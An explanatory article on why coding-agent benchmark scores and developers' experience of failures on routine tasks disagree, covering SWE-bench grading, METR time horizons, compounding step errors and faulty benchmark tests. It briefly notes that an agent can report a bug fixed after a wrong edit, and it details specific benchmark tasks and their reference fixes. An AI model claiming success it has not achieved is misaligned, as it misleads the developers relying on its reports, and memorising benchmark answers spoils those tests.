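# How reliably AI coding models complete routine tasks, and why benchmark scores and developers' experience disagree

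## Coding benchmarks, coding agents and the complaint that they still fail

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop until it reports that the task is finished. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others sell agents to programmers and announce each new model with its scores on coding benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks marked in a fixed way. The scores have risen steeply since 2023, but many programmers report that agents still fail at routine tasks, meaning small, ordinary work that a competent developer would expect to finish without difficulty. The scores and the reports could both be accurate, but understanding how requires knowing what an agent does with a task and what a benchmark score counts.

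### One small bug fix

Django, a popular Python framework for building websites, once accepted usernames that ended in a line break. The pattern that checked usernames ended with a dollar sign, which in Python matches the end of a text or the spot just before a final line break. The human fix was very small, replacing the dollar sign in two places in one file with `\Z`, which matches only the very end of the text. The fix appears in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

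Suppose a developer hands this bug to an agent. The model can only take in and produce text, so a program around it, called the harness, does the rest. The harness determines what the model sees, which tools it can call and when it stops. It sends the model the bug report and a list of tools. The model replies with an action, perhaps a search of the project for "UsernameValidator", and the harness runs the search and adds the output to the conversation. The model then opens the file, finds the pattern and issues an edit. Ideally, it also writes a two-line script to confirm that the check now rejects a username with a trailing line break, and runs the project's existing tests. Then it stops, with a message that the bug is fixed. This whole process is called a run, meaning one independent attempt by one agent at one task. The model can just as easily stop with that message after a wrong edit,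 because nothing in the process guarantees that the message is true.

Epoch AI is a research group that runs its own tests of models. Its methods page, *SWE-bench Verified*, describes a fairly simple harness. The model takes one action per turn, then receives the output and a reminder of how many tokens (the word fragments models read and write) it has left. If it exceeds two million new tokens, the harness submits the code as it stands. The model works in a container without internet access, and Epoch deletes the project history after the bug report so that the model can't look up the human fix.

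These details affect scores. In February 2026 Epoch overhauled its harness, environments and token limits, re-ran key models, and found that they performed significantly better. A score therefore measures a model and a harness together. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports results for such pairs, including GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, and Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's, Claude Code. A developer who uses one of these models in another editor is using a somewhat different system from the one tested.

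### How a SWE-bench task works

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the best-known benchmark of this kind, is built from GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code. Users of a project file "issues" to report bugs or ask for features. Contributors respond with "pull requests", which are proposed changes to the code that the project's maintainers may merge.

Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran those tests before and after applying the contributor's fix, and threw out every case in which no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks, about one pull request in forty.

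Each task gives the agent the text of the issue and a copy of the repository from just before the fix. The agent does not see the tests. Nor does it see the gold patch, the original human-written code change that the benchmark treats as the reference solution. When the agent stops, the grader takes over. A grader is whatever decides whether a run succeeded, which in other settings can be a human reviewer or another model. Here it is two groups of automated tests:

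- tests that fail on the old code and must pass on the new, as evidence that the agent fixed the problem in the issue;
- regression tests that passed before and must go on passing, as evidence that it broke nothing else. The median task has 51 of these.

A run counts as a success only if every test passes, with no partial credit. In the Django case, a natural fail-to-pass test would check that a username with a trailing line break is rejected, while the regression tests would check that ordinary usernames still work. An agent that fixed the pattern in only one of its two places would pass unless a test covered the other.

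Most tasks are bigger than this one. The average issue is 195 words long, the average repository has about 3,000 non-test files, and the average gold patch edits 32.8 lines across 1.7 files. These are still small changes by professional standards, but much of the work is finding the right lines among several hundred thousand.

The usual headline number is pass@1, the average share of single runs that succeed. With N tasks, and cᵢ successes in nᵢ runs at task i:

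pass@1 = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ / nᵢ)

DeepSWE's operators run each agent four times on all 113 of the benchmark's newly written tasks. An agent that succeeds in all four runs on 60 tasks, in two runs on 20 tasks, and in none on the other 33 would have a pass@1 of (60 + 10 + 0) / 113, or about 62%. The score also depends partly on which runs count as failures. Epoch AI notes that DeepSWE counts a run as failed if it times out or exceeds the model's context window, but excludes a run that ends because the provider's servers went down. A developer waiting for a fix would probably count both as failures.

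### The rise in scores

In 2023 the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tested, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of SWE-bench tasks. A search program picked files that shared words with the issue, and the model wrote its change in a single pass, without a loop. When limited to 27,000 tokens of code, the search missed all the relevant files in almost half the tasks. When the researchers gave Claude 2 only the files that the human had edited, it resolved 4.8%. So the model was weak even when given the right files, but some of the later rise in scores presumably comes from harnesses that let a model search for files itself.

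Most scores quoted since then are on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI published in 2024 after software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks for unfair tests and vague descriptions. The best score on it rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. By June, R&D World (2026), working from Anthropic's technical documents, listed Claude Fable 5 at 95.0% and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions, at 95.5%.

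SWE-Bench Pro, a successor with longer tasks, went faster. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best models went from 23.3% to 80.3% on its 731 public tasks in eight months. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives the 80.3% to Fable 5, against 69.2% for Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.8, and 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. (R&D World has Mythos 5 at 80.3% and Fable 5 at 80.0%.)

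OpenAI has since advised against relying on either benchmark, after audits that turned up faulty tests and leaked answers, and other tests now carry more of the weight in launch announcements. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, its comparison with rival models included two of them. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports these scores:

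| Benchmark | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 49.1% | 42.8% | 41.1% |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 69.9% | 65.5% | 61.2% |

FrontierCode comes from Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, and its standard is whether a change is good enough to merge into a real open-source project. That is a much harder test to pass. In June, Fable 5 scored 29.3% on FrontierCode while scoring about 80% on SWE-Bench Pro. Those fifty points separate two results for the same model in the same month, and they are a wider gap than any between the leading models on either test. (The benchmark has changed version since June, so 29.3% and 49.1% do not make a clean series.)

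Scores also depend on how much computation a model uses. Fable 5.2 ran FrontierCode at its "Xhigh" effort setting and Gemini 4 Carbon at "Medium", so their scores are only loosely comparable. More effort does not always help. At its maximum setting, Fable 5.2 cost an average of $44.70 a task and scored lower than at Xhigh.

Newer models do better on every benchmark with a usable series of scores over time, often by a lot. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports a rise from 45.3% to 65.5% between consecutive Anthropic releases on APEX-SWE, whose tasks include building and connecting systems.

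### The complaint

The strongest version of the developers' complaint is roughly as follows. SWE-bench tasks come from large, unfamiliar codebases, and the typical one is harder than most of what a programmer gives an agent in a day. A model that gets 80% or 95% of them right should almost never fail at a small change to an ordinary program. Yet people who use these models daily, and who want them to work, keep getting back changes that are wrong, half done or subtly broken. Nobody can tell beforehand which changes will be bad, so somebody has to check them all, which takes up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. If the scores measured the ability to get programming work done, this shouldn't happen, or it should at least become less common with each release.

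Three different claims tend to travel together under this heading.

The claim that models fail often means that their failure rate is high on a given kind of work at a given date, so one good measurement could settle it. Developer surveys record plenty of frustration that fits this claim, and some benchmark evidence fits it too. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested agents on private code licensed from companies, and the best agent, Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, succeeded in 38.8% of its runs. But the benchmark has only ten tasks, and its 640 runs were spread evenly over eight agents, so the top score represents 31 successes in 80 runs. The tasks also involve things like billing, taxes and moving customers between systems. Failing at most of this work is a real limitation, but little of it is routine in the sense of small and easy.

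The claim that *models are not improving* is about a trend, so testing it takes at least two measurements, at different dates, on comparable tasks. Benchmark records contradict it for benchmark tasks, but it is harder to dismiss for everyday work. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews each major model release, judged in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that for most purposes Fable 5.2 would not be appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's cheaper model. This is one user's impression of two models on sale at the same time, so it doesn't establish a trend, but it does suggest how a model could set a record score without developers noticing much difference. In Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, GPT-6 Astra scored two points above its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while using a third of the tokens, which suggests that someone who switched would have noticed the gain in efficiency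 before the gain in accuracy.

The boldest claim is that models are getting worse, which the technology executive Jamie Twiss has said of recent coding assistants. It needs the same kind of evidence as a claim of stagnation, but the evidence must show a decline. The claim can mean that newer models do worse than older ones or that a product has deteriorated while keeping the same name, and people often confuse the two.

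Whether models still fail often is a separate question from whether they are improving. If failures on routine tasks fell from 40% to 20% in a year, models would be improving fast but still failing often. A model that failed at one task in a hundred both this year and last would rarely fail, but it would not be improving. A story about an agent's mistake yesterday is therefore some evidence of how often agents fail, but on its own it doesn't show whether they are improving. A rising benchmark score can show that models got better at the benchmark's tasks without showing how often they fail at other people's tasks.

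Several explanations could account for the distance between the scores and the complaint, and more than one may be at work:

- The tasks in benchmarks differ from the tasks developers hand over, in how clearly someone has described them as well as in how hard they are.
- Benchmark scores are wrong in themselves, because some tests pass bad solutions or fail good ones, and because some models met the answers in training.
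- A change can pass every test and still be something no maintainer would accept.
- An average over runs conceals inconsistency, so that an agent which handles a task on Monday may fail at the same task on Tuesday.
- Some failures look like successes, and a developer who discovers one a week later pays far more for it than for an obvious crash.
- Developers give agents harder work as the agents improve, which can hold the failure rate steady while ability rises.
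- The headline scores belong to top models at expensive settings, while companies steer everyday work to cheaper ones, as OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* does in offering Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for daily use.
- The model that answers may not be the model on the label, as when independent testers of Fable 5, in the account given by *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, found some of their prompts rerouted to the weaker Opus 4.8.
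- People remember and repeat failures more readily than uneventful successes.
- On routine tasks, the models really have improved less than the scores suggest, or not at all.

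## What a failure rate on routine tasks means

A failure rate is the share of runs that fail on a given set of tasks, so it means little unless those tasks are specified. Complaints about coding agents are mostly about routine tasks, but developers and benchmark designers can mean very different work by "routine".

### What makes a task routine

Whether a task is routine depends on what a competent developer would expect of it, so evaluators have to classify it before the agent attempts it. Otherwise, they can excuse a failure by deciding that the task was harder than it looked, or exaggerate it by deciding that the task was trivial.

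Task length is usually measured by how long the task takes a person, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, bases its best-known measurements on this. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the easiest meaningful steps of a real software project, such as configuring a common open-source package, take about ten minutes, and that the shortest jobs that could stand alone as paid projects take about an hour. One of its nine-minute tasks is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data between two formats, then write a script that does it. Most of what developers call routine presumably takes between a few minutes and an hour.

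But how long a task takes depends heavily on who does it. In a small set of METR's own pull requests, the same researchers found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the issues as the maintainers did. Agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. Agents therefore performed more like skilled developers who are new to a project, whereas a developer who calls a task routine usually knows the project well.

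The number of lines changed is a worse guide to a task's difficulty than the time it takes. Django's username fix changed only two places in one file, but writing it required knowing exactly what a dollar sign matches in a Python regular expression. Renaming a function used in sixty files changes far more lines, but a good editor can do it with one command.

Failure rates also depend on how clear the task is. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether a task is novel or takes place in a changing environment. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones. Agents also seemed to struggle when they got no clear feedback or had to find information they hadn't been given.

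Suppose an online shop has started sending some customers the same reminder email twice, and a developer tells an agent to stop the duplicates. The code's maintainer may remember that a colleague copied the nightly mailing job to a second server last month and never switched it off on the first. The fix is to delete one line from a schedule, which takes five minutes, so the task is about as easy as they get when measured by lines changed or the maintainer's time. But the agent has only the code that writes and sends the emails, and that code contains no mistake. It may well add a check that blocks any second reminder on the same day. This would stop the duplicates, but it would also block legitimate second reminders to customers who have placed two orders.

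A developer can be right that an agent "failed at a one-line fix" even if a benchmark designer, after timing people unfamiliar with the code, correctly lists the same task as taking three hours. To compare an agent's failure rates on routine tasks, readers need to know how long the tasks take, how well the person behind each estimate knew the code, and whether the request included what a newcomer would need.

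### The "one in four" study

One figure for failure on basic work comes from a University of Waterloo press release, *Top AI coding tools make mistakes one in four times*. The study behind it, *StructEval* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), is narrower than the headline suggests. It tested models on structured outputs, meaning text in a fixed format that other software can read or display, such as JSON, a common format for passing named fields between programs, or the HTML of a web page. The benchmark's 2,035 examples cover 44 types of task and 18 formats. In some tasks the model writes a new file from a description, and in others it converts an existing file from one format to another.

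A typical task asks for JSON describing a fictional scientific article, with a title, exactly two authors, a year and a list of keywords. Whether the output is valid JSON counts for 20% of the score, and the share of expected fields it contains counts for 80%. For outputs that produce an image or a page, a second AI model views the result and answers questions about it, and those answers count for 70%.

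The best of the 12 models, GPT-4o, averaged 76.02, and GPT-4.1-mini and o1-mini came within half a point of it. These scores include partial credit, so a score of about 75 doesn't mean that one output in four was wrong, as the headline implies. If the grader looks for five fields and valid JSON contains four of them, the output scores 0.84, but a program that needs the fifth field may still crash. An average of 76 could mean that 24% of outputs were worthless and the rest perfect, or that nearly all of them had something missing. So if the grader was accurate, at least 24% of outputs were imperfect, and the share may have been much higher. But the grader had faults. Human reviewers judged about one in nine of a sample of the visual questions unfair, typically because the answer wasn't visible in the image.

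Scores also varied widely around the average, depending on the format. Most models scored above 90% at producing JSON, HTML, CSV, Markdown and YAML, which programmers use constantly. They did badly at producing TOML, a configuration file format, and at drawing diagrams in code. GPT-4o averaged 91.5 on generating text formats and 65.4 on visual ones. The average would probably have been higher if it had been weighted by how often developers need each format.

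The study is weak evidence about current coding agents. The newest models it tested date from early 2025, and none of them came from Anthropic. The models also had to answer in a single reply, whereas an agent can run its output through a parser, read the error message and try again. The study is decent evidence that models of that time made mistakes on small formatting jobs, but it gives no failure rate for the agents developers use now.

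### Time horizons

METR's measurements cover more recent models and relate failure directly to task length. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Human working time is used here as a measure of the task's difficulty, and an agent that succeeds typically works several times faster than a person.

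Kwa and colleagues first measured it in March 2025, on 170 tasks that ranged from one second to 30 hours of human work. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock, and the researchers took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. Each model then attempted each task about eight times, with automatic scoring. Finally the researchers fitted a curve for every model, relating its success rate to task length:

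success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half.

The 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019, rising from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. The 80% horizons grew at the same pace but were four to six times shorter. For example, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports METR figures that give GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes.

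By early 2026 the best models were nearing the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Mythos had an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026), which relays a post by the academic Ethan Mollick.

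METR published its newest results on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). The update added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about a work week and the current doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. Models did less well on work that calls for judgment. When METR had them design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

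### What the curve predicts for a fifteen-minute task

Take a model with a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of 48 minutes. The two horizons fix the slope:

β = ln 4 / ln(240 / 48) ≈ 0.86

A fifteen-minute task is one-sixteenth as long as the 50% horizon. Since 16 to the power 0.86 is about 10.9, the predicted failure rate is 1 / (1 + 10.9), or about 8%. If both horizons double, the slope stays the same, the ratio of the 50% horizon to the task length becomes 32, and the predicted failure rate drops to about 5%.

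So a model that can handle tasks twice as long as its predecessor could still fails at a fifteen-minute task about once in twenty tries. A developer who gives it ten such tasks a day would see two or three failures in a working week, down from four or five. That is a real improvement, but the developer could easily miss it after a single release.

The answer changes a lot if the fifteen minutes are how long a maintainer would take, because METR's curve is based on the time needed by people new to the code. If contractors take 5 to 18 times as long, a maintainer's fifteen-minute task would count as 75 minutes to four and a half hours on METR's scale. The table applies the same slope to three horizons, the last of which is roughly a work week.

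| 50% and 80% horizons | Predicted failure, 15 minutes for a newcomer | Predicted failure, 15 minutes for a maintainer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours and 48 minutes | 8% | 27% to 53% |
| 8 hours and 96 minutes | 5% | 17% to 38% |
| 40 hours and 8 hours | 1% | 5% to 13% |

These figures are illustrations, not measurements. The factor of 5 to 18 comes from a handful of pull requests in one organization, and good project notes might shrink it for both agents and contractors. Still, differences in familiarity with the code could alone raise a predicted failure rate of 1% to 5% or 13%, high enough that people would complain.

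The slope can also change as horizons grow. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* uses a general capability index in Anthropic's documentation to estimate that Claude Opus 4.8 has a time horizon of 20 hours at 50% success and 2.8 hours at 80%. If that is about right, the 50% horizon grew almost ninefold between GPT-5 and Opus 4.8, while the predicted failure rate on fifteen-minute tasks fell from 14% to 4%. It would have fallen below 3% with GPT-5's slope, but the curve became flatter. Someone who looked only at the 50% horizon would therefore expect more improvement on short tasks than the curve predicts.

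### Why extrapolating to short tasks is risky

All of this relies on the curve in the region where it is least trustworthy. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks. A few broken tasks could also swing the result. Kwa and colleagues could not confidently measure even a 95% horizon. The 80% figure isn't a fully independent measurement either, as METR (2026) explained in a January note on the metric's limits. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so results on long tasks affect its predictions for short ones.

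The shape of the curve also causes trouble. It assumes that failures almost vanish as tasks get very short, but models occasionally fail at tasks that should be very easy. The fitting method penalizes confident predictions that turn out wrong, so a few such failures flatten the whole curve. A flatter curve predicts more failure on short tasks and more success on long ones, so failures on easy tasks can raise the headline number, the 50% horizon. METR (2026) demonstrated this in a March note on its modelling choices, which counted every Opus 4.6 failure on a task under 15 minutes as a success. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

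One remedy METR tried was to cap success at 99.5% on any task, however short. The cap barely matters for fifteen-minute tasks, but it matters a good deal for one-minute tasks. Without the cap, the four-hour model's predicted failure rate on one-minute tasks is 0.9%, and doubling the horizons cuts it to 0.5%. With the cap, the rate falls from 1.4% to 1.0%. If agents make careless errors at some minimum rate that doesn't drop as horizons grow, the smallest tasks will improve the least. Nobody has measured that rate well.

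Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem in METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a three-minute task was almost as hard for the models as a half-hour one. This range covers much of what developers call routine, so human time is a poor way to predict which small tasks an agent will get wrong. The effect on predicted success was largest for GPT-4-era models. For the strongest models, the new curves nearly match the old one, so the finding is a better reason to distrust comparisons among short tasks than to reject METR's recent time horizons.

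The task lengths are noisy too. METR's March note estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, so a task listed at fifteen minutes may really take five or forty-five. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the forum writer ErnestScribbler carried this kind of uncertainty through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. METR's data are thus much better evidence that models are improving than of how often they fail, which is largely what the complaint about routine tasks is about.

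METR's tasks are also tidier than most work because they are self-contained, clearly specified and automatically scored. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that 80% horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its own research work. An 8% failure rate could mean that every task fails occasionally or that a few tasks fail every time.

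### How scores can rise while failures stay common

Even an accurate success rate can mislead, partly because people focus on the successes rather than the failures. Going from 90% to 99% cuts failures tenfold, from ten in a hundred to one, but it looks like a gain of only a tenth. Gorman (2026) makes this point in *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy*, drawing on long experience of training software teams. He adds that the step from 90% to 99% is as hard as everything before it, and the step to 99.9% is as hard again.

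METR's curve fits the first part of this surprisingly well. With the slope used above, each tenfold cut in failures takes nearly four doublings of the time horizon, whether it starts from 10% or from 1%. The curve gives less support to the idea of a wall. At 3.6 months per doubling, each further tenfold cut would take about the same time, a little over a year, if the trend continued and the curve held for short tasks. Both assumptions are very uncertain, and METR has the least data in the region where Gorman thinks effort eventually climbs without limit.

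A developer who says that an agent breaks more things each day than it used to may be right even if the agent has become more reliable, because the developer may also be giving it more work. Suppose a developer gives an agent 5 tasks a day and it succeeds at 80% of them, so it fails once a day on average. A year later the agent succeeds 95% of the time, and the developer, who now trusts it more, gives it 40 tasks a day. The failure rate has fallen by three-quarters, but the agent now fails twice a day on average, and the developer has eight times as many results to check.

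**Task mix.** The proportions of easier and harder tasks can matter even more than their number. Suppose a team gives an agent 100 tasks a month, and both the agent and the team's ambitions grow:

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90 tasks at 90% (81 succeed) | 10 tasks at 30% (3 succeed) | 84% |
| After | 40 tasks at 95% (38 succeed) | 60 tasks at 60% (36 succeed) | 74% |

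The agent has become better at both kinds of task, yet the team's overall success rate has dropped by ten points. Such a shift in the mix of tasks is plausible. An essay by TinyFish, a company that builds AI agents, cites a METR study of developers' speed that failed to produce a trustworthy estimate because access to AI changed which tasks the developers chose to attempt.

However, task mix explains less about routine tasks than people sometimes suppose. In the example, failures on easy tasks fall from nine a month to two, so a team that complained specifically about easy tasks would have less to complain about unless its idea of an easy task had also changed. It could have, because work that seemed ambitious for an agent in 2024 may feel routine in 2026, and people can raise their expectations without noticing. But this explanation needs a record of which tasks people considered easy at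 the time.

An agent can look nearly flawless at each step and still fail half the time, because a task can take many steps that must all go right. If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of getting through 70 such steps is 0.99 to the power 70, or about one half. Even a routine task can take dozens of steps, counting every search, file read, edit and test.

The arithmetic is correct, but real runs don't fit its assumptions very well, partly because steps aren't equally risky. Opening a file almost never goes wrong, while deciding what a vague request means often does. If 67 steps never fail and three each succeed 80% of the time, the average is again about 99% per step, and the chance of finishing is again about one half. A task with only the three risky steps would have the same chance of finishing. A short task can therefore be as likely to fail as a long one if it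 contains the same difficult decision. The duplicate emails are an example, because the whole difficulty was in finding the fault.

METR's results suggest the same thing. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes the wide gap between 50% and 80% horizons. If every minute of work carried the same independent risk of failure, the success rate would fall exponentially with task length, and the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found it to be between a quarter and a sixth. Models fail more on shorter tasks, and succeed more on longer ones, than a constant risk would predict. Differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length would produce that pattern.

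Agents can also correct their errors, which multiplying the success rates of the steps leaves out. Gorman's version of the calculation includes the chance that something catches an error before it spreads. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of steps, and tests or its own checks catch nine in ten of those mistakes, the effective reliability per step is 99.9%, and the chance of finishing 70 steps rises from 49% to 93%. METR's horizons already include any such recovery, because METR scores only the final result. Applying the chain calculation to a success rate from METR's curve would therefore be a mistake.

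Correction doesn't always help, though, and one error can lead to more. TinyFish cites a synthesis of 27 papers which proposes that agents seldom notice and undo an early mistake, so long runs fail more often than the simple power predicts. The evidence is mixed. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which earlier errors raised the later error rate of models that answered without reasoning first. But Qwen3, when allowed to reason, stayed relatively stable up to its hundredth turn. Asking a model to reconsider can also make it replace a right answer with a wrong one. On a routine task, whether an agent corrects its mistake probably depends a good deal on whether the project has tests that would expose it. In the online shop, a test for duplicate emails would pass after the agent's wrong fix, so the agent would have no reason to look further.

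## When the benchmark score itself is wrong: faulty tests and leaked answers

A benchmark's tests can miss a wrong fix, just as the online shop's test for duplicate emails would. Passing a wrong solution is called a false accept and raises the model's score, while failing a correct one is called a false reject and lowers it. Scores can also be too high because a model saw the answers in training or found them in the files that came with the task.

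### Correct solutions that fail and wrong ones that pass

Pylint, a tool that checks Python code for mistakes, includes a program that draws diagrams of a project's classes. A user complained that the diagrams ignored type hints, the notes that state what kind of value a variable holds. The contributor who fixed this happened to put part of the solution in a new function called `get_annotation`, and wrote tests that import the function by that name. The name doesn't appear in the user's complaint. If a solution has no function called `get_annotation`, the import fails and Python stops before running any test in the file. OpenAI pointed out in its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified that many valid solutions fail for this reason.

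Other false rejects come from tests that check more than the task describes. One pull request to SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three bugs in the same function. Its tests cover all three, but the benchmark's task describes only one. Sometimes the tests contradict the task. The Decoder gives an example from SWE-Bench Pro in which the instructions specify one space and the hidden test requires two.

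One example of a false accept is a Pro task from NodeBB, a program for running online forums. The agent has to let people register with only an invitation and no email address. But the tests supply an email address in every registration, so an agent that left the old requirement in place could pass. The original contributor had adjusted existing tests to fit the new code but added none to check the new feature.

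A single test can cause both errors. In flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, the "is not one of" comparison once did exactly the same thing as "is one of". The Pro task built from that code kept the tests written for the faulty version, so a correct comparison fails and a wrong one passes. (Tests can also be right that a patch works when the project's maintainers would still turn it down, which METR (2026) found to be common.)

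### How many tasks are faulty

OpenAI's February audit covered 138 of the 500 Verified tasks, those that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they raised. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details, as in the pylint case. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the task didn't mention, and the remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

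The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, not to all of Verified. The audit covered tasks that o3, a strong model, kept failing, which is where false rejects would be concentrated. It found 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. That is a minimum, because the audit left out the other 362 tasks, but it is already well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10%. The audit also missed most false accepts, because o3 would probably have consistently passed any task whose tests accept bad work, and the task would then have been left out.

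Other researchers have used AI agents to audit benchmarks. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that gathers a benchmark's files and writes up each suspected fault with the evidence for it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Coding Agents Have Converged* that this audit found quality problems in over a quarter of tasks, and that removing the faulty ones raised average Verified scores by 9.9%, so the faults had, on balance, made agents look worse.

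In February OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, but it withdrew the advice in July after auditing Pro as well. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks, and flagged 286 as suspect. AI agents then investigated those 286 by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a parallel review, five engineers examined each flagged task, forming their own view before seeing the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%. The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agent-assisted review in 4.1%.

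OpenAI had a stake in the result, because in June Anthropic's Fable 5 had beaten OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on Pro by more than 20 points. But outsiders had already found similar problems. The day after OpenAI recommended Pro, an independent auditor posted a review of 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks, done largely with Claude's help, and concluded that Pro was much worse than Verified. The auditor's main complaint was that many tests barely checked the requested feature. Someone else later went through the whole benchmark and estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable because the tests were too narrow or the instructions too ambiguous.

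The startup Datacurve measured something more useful for correcting a score, because it counted wrong verdicts instead of faulty tasks. It drew 30 random tasks from Pro and had ten model configurations attempt each one three times. A language model then judged whether each of the 900 resulting patches really solved the problem. VentureBeat reports that Pro's tests made false accepts at a rate of 8.5% and false rejects at a rate of 24%. (Datacurve gives 8% and 25% on its own site.)

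The 8.5% and 24% must both be shares of all runs, because they add up to 32.5% and VentureBeat puts the overall share of wrong verdicts at about 32%. VentureBeat instead describes them as the share of wrong solutions that passed and the share of correct solutions that failed, but then the overall share would have to lie between 8.5% and 24%. Assuming that the judge was right, the true success rate in the sample was 15.5 points higher than the score (24 minus 8.5).

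That assumption deserves some doubt. The judge was a language model, and 30 tasks is a small sample. Datacurve also published the audit to launch a competing benchmark, DeepSWE, on which the same method found error rates of only 0.3% and 1.1%. Still, OpenAI's audits also found many false rejects, so the direction of Datacurve's finding is believable.

This finding and the independent auditor's complaint about lenient tests can both be right, because lenient tests could be very common and still cause fewer wrong verdicts. A lenient test causes a false accept only when an agent submits bad work, whereas a test that requires a function name the task never mentioned can fail one good solution after another. On Pro, at least in May, faulty tests seem to have lowered scores more than they raised them. That weakens faulty tests as an explanation for why some developers find that agents do worse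 than the scores suggest.

### Correcting a score for the grader's mistakes

If the error rates are known, the correction is simple. Let p be the true success rate, r the share of correct solutions that the grader fails, and f the share of wrong solutions that it passes. Correct solutions add p(1 − r) to the observed pass rate q, and wrong ones add (1 − p)f:

q = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f

Solving for p gives

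p = (q − f) / (1 − f − r)

If r is 20% and f is 10%, an observed score of 59% corresponds to a true success rate of (0.59 − 0.10) / 0.70, or 70%. The table shows the scores the same grader would give models of different ability.

| True success rate | Observed score | True failure rate | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 38% | 60% | 62% |
| 80% | 66% | 20% | 34% |
| 90% | 73% | 10% | 27% |
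| 99% | 79% | 1% | 21% |

A real gain of ten points appears as a gain of seven, because the factor (1 − f − r) shrinks all changes alike. Constant grading error therefore makes a real trend look less steep, but it can't create an upward trend when true success isn't rising, as long as the grader does better than chance.

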